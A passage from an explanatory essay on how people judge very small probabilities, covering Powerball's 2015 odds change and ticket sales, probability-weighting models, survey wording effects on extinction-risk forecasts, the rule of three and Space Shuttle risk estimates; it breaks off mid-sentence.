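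Powerball's organisers lengthened the odds because they wanted fewer jackpot winners. An Iowa Lottery spokeswoman said that people had been winning jackpots at lower levels and that national sales had slipped a little (Jordan, 2015, *Powerball jackpots get longer odds to ensure more enticing prizes*). When nobody wins, the prize money rolls over to the next drawing, so longer odds give the jackpot more time to grow.

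Suppose that 20 million people each buy one ticket with random numbers. Someone wins the jackpot in about 11% of drawings at the old odds and in about 7% at the new ones. The chance of 20 drawings in a row without a winner rises from 10% to 25%. (Real sales climb with the jackpot, which makes such long runs rarer in both versions.)

The figures below come from *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?* (Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues, 2021). The jackpots are cash values, which are about 59% of the totals Powerball advertises for 30 yearly payments.

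| | January 2012 to October 2015 | After October 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the jackpot | 1 in 175 million | 1 in 292 million |
| Average jackpot in cash | $66 million | $101 million |
| Chance of the $1 million second prize | 1 in 5.2 million | 1 in 11.7 million |
| Chance of any prize | 1 in 32 | 1 in 25 |
| Average winnings from the jackpot per $2 ticket | $0.38 | $0.34 |
| Average winnings from all prizes per $2 ticket | $0.74 | $0.66 |

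Players became more likely to win something, because it is easier to match one Powerball out of 26 than one out of 35. But about nine in ten of those wins are worth $4. The average ticket returned 8 cents less than before.

According to *Powerball dropped revamp that gave better odds*, a 2016 Associated Press story in the Observer-Reporter, Powerball's organisers voted in 2014 for a more generous version of the game. It would also have produced larger jackpots, with a jackpot chance of 1 in 286 million and a better chance of winning $1 million. They later dropped it because they feared it was too complicated.

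### Jackpots and sales

Within about three months of the change to odds of 1 in 292 million, the Powerball jackpot reached a record $1.6 billion and ticket sales rose sharply. One run of rollovers doesn't show how players reacted to the odds, because the timing of rollovers depends on luck.

Lockwood and colleagues analysed 2,035 drawings of Powerball and its main rival, Mega Millions, between 2010 and 2020. The average drawing sold 23 million tickets, and the busiest sold 652 million. They used the luck involved in rollovers to separate the effect of a large jackpot from other reasons for high sales, comparing drawings in which the jackpot had rolled over with drawings in which it hadn't.

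Each extra 10 cents in the jackpot's expected value (its size multiplied by the chance of winning) raised sales by about 19%. At the new odds, the jackpot has to grow by about $29 million to add 10 cents. The increases compound, so by this estimate a cash jackpot of $300 million sells four or five times as many tickets as the $24 million minimum. A lottery can therefore earn more from a few enormous jackpots than from many medium ones.

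Lockwood and colleagues also checked whether sales shifted when the organisers changed a game's format without changing its price, as Powerball's did in 2015. They found no significant effect after controlling for the jackpot's expected value. Because expected value already includes the odds, this result doesn't show that players ignored them. If players had looked only at the size of the jackpot, sales at a given expected value should have risen after Powerball's change, because the jackpot needed to produce that expected value was now 67% larger.

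An analysis that John Spry co-wrote for *Applied Economics* in 2024 suggests that the odds had some effect on sales. It covers Powerball and Mega Millions drawings from 2010 to 2019 and found that each game's redesign raised the average jackpot but made sales less responsive to jackpot size. Players may have taken the longer odds into account, since an extra million dollars in the jackpot is worth less when the chance of winning is smaller, or they may have got used to large jackpots.

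The economist Victor Matheson told Holy Cross Magazine that sales are much more sensitive to jackpot size than to the odds of winning. He also described a halo effect, in which sales stay high for a while after somebody wins a huge prize. But players also care about value. A review by Grote and Matheson cites early studies that found a ticket's effective price had no significant effect on sales, and later ones that found lower sales when the lottery kept a larger share of the money.

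### Judging the odds by how often somebody wins

In the lotto games of the 1980s, large states sold more tickets per person than small ones, although their players had a much smaller chance of winning. *The Peculiar Scale Economies of Lotto* (Cook and Clotfelter 1991, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1993) suggests that players judge their chance of winning by how often someone wins, rather than by their own odds.

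Larger jackpots partly explain why people in larger states bought more tickets, but the chance of winning fell roughly in proportion to a state's population. Suppose one state has 2 million players and odds of 1 in 2 million, and another has 20 million players and odds of 1 in 20 million. If everyone buys one ticket, the second state's jackpot can be ten times as large, but each player's chance of winning it is a tenth as large. The expected value of a ticket is the same in both states, so it gives people in the larger state no reason to buy more.

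Cook and Clotfelter proposed that players judge their chances by how often they hear that someone has won. In this example, at least one person wins in about 63% of drawings in either state. Players in the large state hear of winners just as often, so their chance feels the same, but the prize is ten times larger.

On this theory, the 2015 change should have hurt Powerball, since longer odds mean fewer winners. According to Lockwood and colleagues, the average gap between jackpot wins in the two national games rose from 7.4 drawings in 2010–2011 to 15.4 in 2018–2019. With two drawings a week in each game, someone still won one of the two jackpots about once a month, which may have been often enough for the jackpot to seem winnable.

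Cook and Clotfelter inferred players' beliefs from sales figures, but a preference for very large prizes could produce the same sales pattern even among people who knew their odds.

### Decision weights

Psychologists usually describe such choices with prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and in which each probability influences a choice through its decision weight. In the simplest case, a ticket that pays a prize x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is worth

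w(p) × v(x)

to the player, where v(x) is the value of the prize and w(p) is the decision weight. If w(p) were always equal to p, people would treat every probability at face value. In experiments, they tend to act as if a 5% chance were larger than 5% and a 95% chance were smaller than 95%. A graph of weight against probability therefore looks like a stretched, backward S.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed this formula for the curve in 1992:

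w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

They estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. With γ = 1, the weight would equal the probability. The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed another formula in 1998, and the simpler of his two versions is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

where ln is the natural logarithm and α is often set at about 0.65.

In Prelec's formula, a chance p of 1 in 292,201,338 gives −ln p = 19.49. Raising this to the power 0.65 gives 6.89, and the weight is exp(−6.89), or about 0.00101. The same steps for the old odds of 1 in 175,223,510 give 18.98, 6.78 and a weight of about 0.00114. The change in odds cut the true chance of winning by 40% but the weight by only 11%.

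The average jackpot grew by 53% after the same change. If value grows as x^0.88, as Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the larger jackpot would be worth about 45% more to players. After adjusting for the lower weight on the probability of winning, the chance at the jackpot would be about 29% more attractive than before, although its expected value fell from 38 cents to 34.

### Stretching the curve beyond the data

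These numbers are extrapolations far beyond the data. Researchers fitted the two formulas to choices with chances of 1% or more, where they nearly agree. The table applies both formulas to smaller and smaller chances.

| Chance | Weight, Tversky and Kahneman | Weight, Prelec | Prelec's weight divided by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.186 | 0.179 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.067 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.00022 | 0.0040 | 18 |
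| 1 in 175 million | 0.0000094 | 0.00114 | 122 |
| 1 in 292 million | 0.0000069 | 0.00101 | 148 |

In 2015, Powerball's jackpot odds went from 1 in 175 million to 1 in 292 million. For this change, Tversky and Kahneman's formula lowers the weight people give to the chance of winning by 27%, and Prelec's lowers it by 11%. Between the old and new odds, the log-log slope of weight against probability is 0.61 for Tversky and Kahneman's formula and 0.23 for Prelec's. A laboratory study of ordinary gambles could hardly distinguish the two formulas, but they give different predictions of how much the longer odds should matter to players.

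Both weights also imply unrealistically high ticket prices. A cash jackpot of $101 million has a value of about 11.1 million on the x^0.88 scale. Multiplying by Prelec's weight gives about 11,200, which converts back to about $40,000, the amount a player should be willing to pay for a single ticket. With the other weight, the amount is about $137, yet many Americans won't pay $2 for a ticket.

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people in Britain to choose between a certain life situation and a gamble that might lead to a better or a worse one. The chance of the worse outcome was as low as one in a million. To check whether people exaggerating small probabilities could have distorted the results, the researchers needed the decision weight for that chance, meaning how heavily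 people count it when they choose. They found no study that had measured decision weights for probabilities below 1%.

Cooper and colleagues extended a curve that Richard Gonzalez and George Wu fitted in 1999 to show how much weight people give to different probabilities. With the typical participant's settings, it gives one in a million a weight of about 0.002, or 2,000 times the true probability. With the settings of the participant who exaggerated small chances the most, the weight is 30,000 times the probability. Cooper and colleagues present these figures as extrapolations and used them only to check how sensitive their conclusions were.

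### A weight estimated from ticket sales

Researchers can use lottery sales to estimate how much weight buyers give to odds this small, without extrapolating from laboratory experiments. Lockwood and colleagues compared how buyers responded to a lower ticket price and to a larger jackpot. For someone who uses true probabilities, an extra dollar of expected winnings can't be worth more than a dollar off the price. But dollar for dollar, sales responded about 3.5 times as strongly to expected jackpot winnings as to price.

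Even this understates the weight, because an extra dollar matters much less to a person who has just won a fortune. The calculation is

weight / probability = (response to jackpot / response to price) / (value of an extra dollar after winning, relative to its value now)

After allowing for income tax, the first part is about 5. Lockwood and colleagues assumed that the value of money grows with the logarithm of wealth, so an extra dollar is worth about 1/65 as much to a winner. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a weight about 323 times the true probability. In their main model, the weight is 230 times the true probability.

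This exaggeration is enormous, but it is far smaller than the factor of about 296,000 that Prelec's formula implies. The estimate depends on the assumed value of money.

Because of a 1996 court ruling, California can't offer fixed lower prizes, so its second prize also rolls over when nobody wins. In 2014 the second prize ranged from $183,000 to $7.7 million, but sales hardly responded. The estimated weight on that prize is only about 0.4 times the true probability of winning it.

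The standard formulas can't easily produce both results. In the 1992 version of prospect theory, the weight on the second prize is the weight of winning at least that prize minus the weight of winning the jackpot. With Prelec's formula and its usual setting, this comes to 0.0012, slightly more than the weight on the jackpot. If these formulas were right, players would have been very excited about a larger second prize.

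Ticket buyers may not have known how big the second prize was. Lotteries put the jackpot on billboards, but Californians had to work out the next second prize from the results of the last drawing. Lockwood and colleagues answer that if advertising a bigger second prize raised sales more than a bigger jackpot did, lotteries could have moved money from the jackpot to the second prize at no cost. Instead, they usually moved money from the second prize to the jackpot.

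The formula that Lockwood and colleagues settled on is simpler. The jackpot gets a weight of

0.000000785 + 0.36 × p

as long as p is above zero, and lower prizes get only 0.36 × p. Nearly all of the jackpot's weight comes from the constant, which a player attaches to having any chance at all. By this formula, the 2015 change lowered the weight by only 0.1%. However, Lockwood and colleagues fitted the formula to the jackpot and second prize at a single set of odds. They assumed that the constant stays the same at other odds, and their estimates don't test this.

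### Noisy coding of probabilities

Decision weights describe a pattern but don't explain it. In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argue that the curve of decision weights arises because the brain stores probabilities imprecisely and then estimates them as well as it can from what it stored. Similarly, people's estimates of deaths can vary less than the true numbers because they regress toward a typical value.

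In their model, a probability p produces an inner signal m:

m = F(p) + noise

People can tell nearby probabilities apart where F is steep, because the signals differ clearly, but noise makes them hard to distinguish where F is flat. A person then combines the signal with expectations about which probabilities are common, and estimates the average of the probabilities that could have produced that signal.

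For example, a person's impression of a small chance might be reliable only to within a factor of two. An impression of 4% could come from a true chance of 2% or 8%. If these are equally likely, the average is 5%, so the person overestimates. Near certainty, the same thing happens with the chance that the event won't happen, so an impression of 96% becomes an estimate of 95%. The resulting curve of estimates is too high for small chances and too low for large ones.

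Tong and colleagues show mathematically that three forces shape the errors. Noise near 0 or 1 pushes estimates inward, because they can't go past those limits. Estimates also shift away from regions where people distinguish probabilities finely, as in the example, and toward probabilities that people expect to meet. The limits alone would cause the largest errors right next to 0 and 1, but the observed curve shows almost no error there. Tong and colleagues therefore predicted that people distinguish probabilities most finely near 0 and 1.

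Tong and colleagues tested the prediction by reanalysing three sets of data. In one, 86 people judged what percentage of the dots in a display had a given colour. In another, 75 people chose between gambles and sure amounts until their choices showed what each gamble was worth to them. In the third, 153 people made about 187,000 choices between gambles. The researchers estimated the shape of F from the data instead of choosing a formula for it. In all three cases, precision was highest near 0 and 1, and their model fitted better than standard weighting formulas and better than a version with equal precision everywhere.

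They also ran a new experiment to test whether expectations affect estimates. Twenty-six people judged the share of coloured dots in displays where two shares, one below 50% and one above, came up most often. Their estimates moved toward both shares. A rival theory, in which people are most precise about the probabilities they meet most often, predicted that estimates would move away from them. Another theory allowed estimates to move toward only one share, so it could not explain the result. The estimated precision was still highest near 0 and 1, so the participants seem to have learned new expectations without changing how finely they distinguished probabilities.

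The winning model is very flexible, with up to 403 adjustable parameters per person in the dot task. Tong and colleagues penalised it heavily for this flexibility, and it also best predicted the answers they had left out of the fitting. The new experiment is small but a stronger test than the reanalyses, because the theories predicted opposite results.

The account may not extend to lottery odds. Tong and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into 200 points, about half a percentage point apart, so 1 in 175 million and 1 in 292 million are both indistinguishable from zero in their analysis. Lottery players also read the odds as digits and can reread them at any time, so any blurring must come from how they interpret the numbers.

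### Stated and experienced odds

The weights above apply to probabilities that people have been told. When people learn the chances by trying something repeatedly, they often act as if rare events never happen. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared the choices students make when they read the odds with the choices they make when they learn by sampling. One group read a description of two options, such as a sure $3 or a 10% chance of $32. Another group saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice that counted. The gamble was worth more on average, at $3.20, but only 20% of the students who sampled chose it, compared with 48% of those who read the description.

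Much of the gap comes from small samples. Someone who presses the gamble's button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the $32. A person who never sees it has no reason to choose that button. Even a person who sees the prize once may give more weight to recent draws, which usually paid nothing. Researchers disagree about how much of the gap remains when people have seen the rare event as often as its probability implies.

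No lottery player could buy enough tickets to learn the jackpot odds from experience. Someone who bought two Powerball tickets a week for 50 years would have 5,200 tickets and about a 1 in 56,000 chance of winning the jackpot. They would also win about 200 small prizes, mostly of $4. In their experience, tickets would often win a little but almost certainly never win the jackpot.

If regular players went by this experience alone, most should lose interest. But they also see the odds in print and hear about winners on the news. Those winners come from many millions of tickets, so the news gives players a misleading substitute for the experience they lack. This fits Cook and Clotfelter's explanation of why players in large states don't mind their longer odds.

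### Fun, dreaming and mistakes

People may also buy tickets for reasons that have little to do with misjudging the odds. Lockwood and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 2,879 American adults in 2020 about their lottery spending. As in the insurance auctions, many people (over 40%) reported spending nothing, while others spent heavily, with the top tenth of spenders accounting for 56% of the total.

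The average respondent believed that lotteries pay out 29% of their takings in prizes, but the true figure is 60%. A general belief that lotteries are generous therefore can't explain why people play, although those who thought the payout was higher did spend more.

People who agreed that playing the lottery "seems fun" spent much more on it than others. When Lockwood and colleagues added this answer to their analysis, along with measures of risk aversion and of how much people enjoy thinking about winning, the share of variation in spending they could explain rose from 16% to 36%.

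Some people may buy lottery tickets for the pleasure of imagining a new life, which could explain why longer odds put so few people off. They need some chance of winning to enjoy the dream, but 1 in 292 million serves as well as 1 in 175 million, and a larger jackpot may even make the dream better. These players will behave as if they exaggerate tiny probabilities, even if they understand them perfectly. At the average jackpot, a $2 ticket costs $1.34 after average winnings, which is cheap for an evening's entertainment.

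The evidence that people buy lottery tickets to dream about winning is weaker than the evidence that they buy them for fun. Respondents who enjoyed thinking about winning spent more on tickets, but this link became too small to distinguish from zero when Lockwood and colleagues used a second survey a year later to correct for careless or unstable answers. The link between fun and spending became stronger. The two questions overlap, since for many players much of the fun may be dreaming about winning.

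Experiments summarised in an annotated bibliography by Grote and Matheson suggest that people are also attracted to chance itself. Neither distorted probability weights nor an unusual appetite for large sums could explain the choices people made. Lockwood and colleagues also doubt that lottery players have an unusual appetite for large sums. When they asked 200 people to choose between $110 million for certain and a 50% chance of $200 million, only 2% took the gamble.

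Mistakes still seem to explain some of the spending. People who did worse on questions about finance and probability spent more, as did those who felt that they played too much. Lockwood and colleagues estimate that Americans would spend 43% less on lotteries if everyone had perfect self-control, correct beliefs about payouts and the skills of the best scorers on those questions. They attribute about 30% of the gap between the weight people give the jackpot and its true probability to such errors, and the rest to real preferences such as the pleasure of anticipation. Both estimates depend on the errors causing the spending, which a survey can't establish. For example, heavy players might say that they play too much because they have lost a lot of money.

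## Asking for the chance of human extinction in percentages and in odds

Nobody can check the chance that humanity will die out by 2100 the way they can check the odds of winning Powerball, by counting the combinations of numbers. Every figure for it is therefore somebody's judgment, and it depends to a surprising degree on how the question is worded. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked members of the public for this chance in percentages and in odds, the median answer in odds was lower by a factor of 750,000.

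### The tournament and the public survey

The survey accompanied the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. They gave the chances of various disasters as percentages and tried to persuade each other online. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's 2023 post introducing the results, reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

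For comparison, the researchers put similar questions to 912 college graduates. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the public's answers were so close to those of the experts and superforecasters that he first wondered whether the institute had needed either group.

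The researchers then went back to the same pool of people, this time first showing them ten examples of events with known chances. The examples included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Form of the answer | Extinction by 2100 from any cause (median) | Extinction by 2100 caused by AI (median) |
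|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public | Percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public | 1 in X, after ten examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

Since 5% is 1 in 20, the answer for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000 (15,000,000 / 20), and the answer for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. With a world population of 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530. A government that weighed the cost of a safety programme against expected deaths could reach opposite conclusions from the two surveys.

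The ratio between the two risks stayed roughly the same, however. AI accounted for two-fifths of the median total in the first survey and half in the second. Respondents seem to have had some idea of how the risk from AI compared with the total, but hardly any idea of how large either was.

### What changed between the two questions

The second survey changed the notation and added examples at the same time, and either change could have lowered the answers.

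A percentage box encourages people to enter a whole number between 1 and 100. To express 1 in 15 million as a percentage, a respondent has to type about 0.0000067, which most people have never had a reason to do. In a "1 in X" box, making the chance ten times smaller takes one more zero. Someone who means "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 1% in the percentage box and 1 in 10 million in the other. Karger gave Rodriguez the example of a podcast interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he recalled it, Khan said she was an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

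One forum commenter wrote that 0.1% feels like a low chance and 1 in 1,000 like a high one, although they are equal. Laboratory studies have often found that "1 in X" wording makes a risk seem larger. To convey the same sense of unlikelihood, a person would then have to give a smaller chance in odds than in percentages, but these effects are far too small to explain a millionfold difference.

The examples could also have lowered the answers by themselves. Respondents could see that a newborn's chance of becoming president is 1 in 10 million, and many may have thought that human extinction was about as far-fetched. The median answer, 1 in 15 million, was close to that example. Still, it was reasonable to offer examples, because tiny chances, such as the accident risks at chemical plants, are hard to judge without comparisons.

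But lightning and the presidency are odd comparisons for extinction, because people face those chances separately, while extinction would happen to everyone together. A world war or a pandemic that kills millions would have been a closer comparison, and since both happened in the twentieth century, the chances listed for them would have been much larger.

Because the odds question came second, respondents may also have taken being asked again as a sign that their first answers were wrong. The survey had no group that answered the percentage question twice, so nobody knows how much this mattered.

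### Anchoring

The examples may have lowered the answers through anchoring, in which a starting number pulls estimates toward it. Anchoring probably also raised the Oregon students' estimates of deaths when they had been told the toll from car accidents. It can happen even when the number has nothing to do with the question. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, from 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

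One explanation is that people start from the number they are shown and stop adjusting too soon, as the bidders in the Colorado insurance experiments seemed to do. Another is that they take the number as a hint about which answers are normal. That is reasonable when a researcher gives them a list of examples, but not when the number comes from a wheel of fortune. A blank percentage box may also suggest what a normal answer is, because people associate percentages with elections and exam marks. If so, both groups of answers about extinction were anchored, and there is as much reason to doubt the 5% as the 1 in 15 million.

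The extinction survey produced a much larger shift than the wheel did. The higher number on the wheel was 6.5 times the lower one and made estimates 1.8 times as large, a log-log slope of about 0.3. If the anchors in the extinction survey were 1% and 1 in 10 million, a difference of 100,000 times, the same slope would have made the answers differ by a factor of about 40. This crude extrapolation suggests that people did more than shift their answers toward the examples, perhaps because they knew something about the United Nations and nothing about the probability of extinction.

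Anchoring can leave comparisons intact, as it did for the two risks in the survey. In an experiment that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2003, students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers before bidding for wine and other goods. Students with high digits bid two to three times as much as those with low ones, but nearly all the students bid more for the better of two wines. The researchers called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness".

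### An experiment that would separate the causes

Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about whether the notation or the examples mattered more. One proposed a test that would show one group the rare examples as percentages and another group only common examples as odds, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6) or a lifetime risk of dying in a car accident (1 in 100). Combining each notation with rare, common or no examples gives six conditions, and the institute's surveys cover two of them.

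| Examples shown first | Answer as a percentage | Answer as 1 in X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Not tested |
| Common events only, down to 1 in 100 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Common and rare events, down to 1 in 10 million | Not tested | 1 in 15 million |

Each group should be new people who answer only once. If the notation caused the fall, everyone in the right-hand column would give tiny chances, whatever examples they saw. If the examples caused it, both groups in the bottom row would give tiny chances. The two causes could also depend on each other, for instance if people copy a rare example only when the answer box makes it easy to write.

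With 100 people in each group, the experiment could measure the difference between the two groups to within a factor of three, which is small compared with a factor of 750,000. This assumes that individual answers scatter by about one and a half orders of magnitude, as the spread of the tournament's forecasts suggests.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his team at the institute repeated the odds question without the lowest example, and that several people chose the lowest number still on the list. This is good evidence that the examples affected people's answers, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the notation. It also makes the median of 1 in 15 million hard to interpret, because some of these respondents may have meant only that extinction was less likely than anything else they had been shown.

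### Whether experts and superforecasters are less affected

The tournament's percentages have influenced policy debates and academic work, so it matters whether its participants would also have given far lower figures if asked for odds. One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the wording probably affected them less than it did the public, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters should be more comfortable with probabilities.

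A commenter who had raised the problem agreed but said that a smaller effect could still be very large. If asking for odds lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude, half as many as for the public, their 1% would become 1 in 100,000. If it lowered experts' answers by four, their 6% would become about 1 in 170,000. By September 2024 the institute had not asked either group the odds question.

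The participants' individual forecasts give some indirect evidence that the percentage format did not stop everyone from giving a tiny chance. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted 157 forecasts of extinction by 2100 to yearly risks. Converted back to the whole period, the forecasts above zero have a median of about 2%. The lowest 5% of them are below roughly 1 in 100,000, and the highest 5% are above 49%. The smallest is 1 in 100 billion, so some participants were evidently willing to type many zeros.

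Five people, all superforecasters, put the chance at exactly zero. Grilo calls zero unreasonable, because nobody can be infinitely sure that humanity will survive, and supposes that the five meant an astronomically low risk. They could not have written zero in odds, and would have had to decide between 1 in a million and 1 in a trillion. The median might have changed little or a great deal, depending on how the people who wrote 1% would have answered in odds.

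Ordinary debate changed the forecasts far less than the change of question did. During the tournament, the median forecast for extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3% among AI experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI. Their estimates of the risk by 2100 differed by a factor of 250, which is large but far smaller than the factor of 750,000 produced by the change of question. Many hours of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

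Skill at other forecasts is of limited help in estimating the chance of extinction. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported on 38 of the tournament's questions that had been resolved. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The public did much worse, and its typical member would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. That supports the employee's view that participants are better at handling probabilities. But participants' accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of extinction risk. An expert who predicts the price of hydrogen well may be no better than others at telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

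The superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. One such result doesn't prove that the 2.3% forecast was wrong, since events with that probability should happen about once in 43 cases. We would need many such forecasts to tell whether people's small percentages are too small.

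### The institute's later work on small chances

After the tournament, the institute listed five subjects for further research in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, including finding and validating better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts. Pavel Atanasov led a large experiment on this. By September 2024, his team had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger warned that this result might not hold up. A year later, the institute still listed methods for improving such forecasts as future work.

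Researchers test the formats by asking about rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators, and seeing which format brings people closest to the truth. Karger demonstrated this to Luisa Rodriguez during the interview. She first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was lower than 1 in a million. When he told her the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, reasoning that fatal stings must be somewhat more common. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000.

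The reference figure helped Rodriguez because she knew something about stings and lightning and could work out which was more likely. It also raised her estimate, so reference figures do not always push people toward tiny numbers. People have no such knowledge about extinction, so they may give a number of about the same size as the reference figure.

Karger accepts that a method that works for lightning may fail for extinction, because the risk of lightning can be estimated from past deaths and there is no comparable record for extinction. He suggests working up to the extinction question through ones that are partly uncertain, such as a random person's chance of being killed by lightning 50 years from now, when technology may have changed the risk.

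The Forecasting Research Institute has kept using percentages for disasters. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that a panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026 put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, so these figures are not comparable with those for extinction. They also don't show what the panel would have said in odds.

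### Why rewards for accuracy fail

Many forecasting contests pay people more for accurate probabilities, but this incentive almost disappears when the chances are very small. Suppose a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, a common rule that rewards honest answers. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a chance of 1 in 100,000 scores −0.00001, and someone who said 1 in a million scores −0.000001. At $1,000 per point, the second person would earn about 0.9 cents more.

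Rewarding accurate forecasts of extinction is also difficult, because nobody would be left to pay or collect the reward if it happened. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes extinction as a subject with extreme stakes and slow feedback on accuracy. For the distant questions, the tournament therefore asked participants for their own beliefs and also paid them to predict what superforecasters and other experts would say. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, a reward for predicting superforecasters' answers had improved accuracy about as much as a reward for being right. But if the percentage format pushes everyone's answers up, a participant can predict those answers perfectly without correcting the error.

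*The Probability Conflation* (2023) raises a different objection to using such contests for rare disasters. It is part of a dispute that the statistician Nassim Taleb and his co-authors have with Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasting, and his colleagues. Taleb's side argues that the chance that a loss exceeds some threshold reveals little about how large the loss will be if it does. A disaster with a 9% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity could kill 800 million people or several billion. This is a serious problem for forecasts of catastrophe, but a smaller one for extinction, because extinction always means that everyone dies.

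### The rule of three

The most direct way to check a small probability is to observe many trials and count the failures. If no failure has occurred in n independent trials, the failure rate could still be well above zero. Statisticians ask how large the rate p could be before such a clean record became surprising. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n, and setting it at 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

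n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on p after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A rate higher than 3/n would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1 in a million, a researcher therefore needs about 3 million trials without a failure.

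Each year of human history can be treated as a trial in which extinction did not happen. Homo sapiens has existed for about 300,000 years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000 a year, on the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. Over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, that adds up to about 1 in 1,300. The bound is somewhat unreliable, because any species able to look back on its record must have survived, however high its risk was.

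If the bound is roughly right, natural causes can't account for the public's 5%, though they could account for either 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 15 million. Nearly all of the 5% would have to come from new dangers such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, so the same rule gives an upper bound of almost 4% a year on the chance that they end humanity. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is close to that high, but the record alone can't rule it out.

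### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle is a rare case in which experts gave very different small probabilities and later events showed who was closer. The shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities, and management gave the lowest.

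Feynman noted that with a risk of 1 in 100,000, one could launch every day for about 300 years and expect only one loss. He also cited a safety officer at the Kennedy Space Center who had studied almost 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 24. The failure rate for mature rockets alone might be 1 in 50, and with great care perhaps below 1 in 100. Feynman thought a rate of 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach with the technology of the day.

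The flight record before the accident could not have settled the question. The first 24 flights had all returned, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 8 on the risk. Either side would have expected that record, since the chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the true risk was 1 in 100 and 99.98% if it was 1 in 100,000. Feynman accused NASA of treating earlier successes as evidence of safety even when seals in the rockets had been damaged, and compared this to a player of Russian roulette who takes comfort from having survived the first shot.

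The shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, and the programme ended in 2011 with two shuttles lost in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on each flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of losing two or more would have been 39%. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about 1 in 1.1 million, so the engineers' estimate was plainly nearer the truth.

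With only two losses, the true average risk could have been anywhere from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The shuttle also changed between flights, and a later NASA analysis put the risk at around 1 in 10 on the early flights and 1 in 90 on the last ones. A programme that flies a hundred times can roughly test an estimate of 1 in 100, but confirming the managers' figure would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

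### When the calculation itself may be wrong

For risks too rare to count, people rely on calculations or arguments, and these can contain mistakes. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discussed this in a 2010 paper, *Probing the Improbable*. They pointed out that when an expert calculates the chance of a disaster, the result is really the chance of the disaster if the argument is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made an error in the arithmetic. Let A stand for "the argument is sound" and X for "the disaster happens". Then

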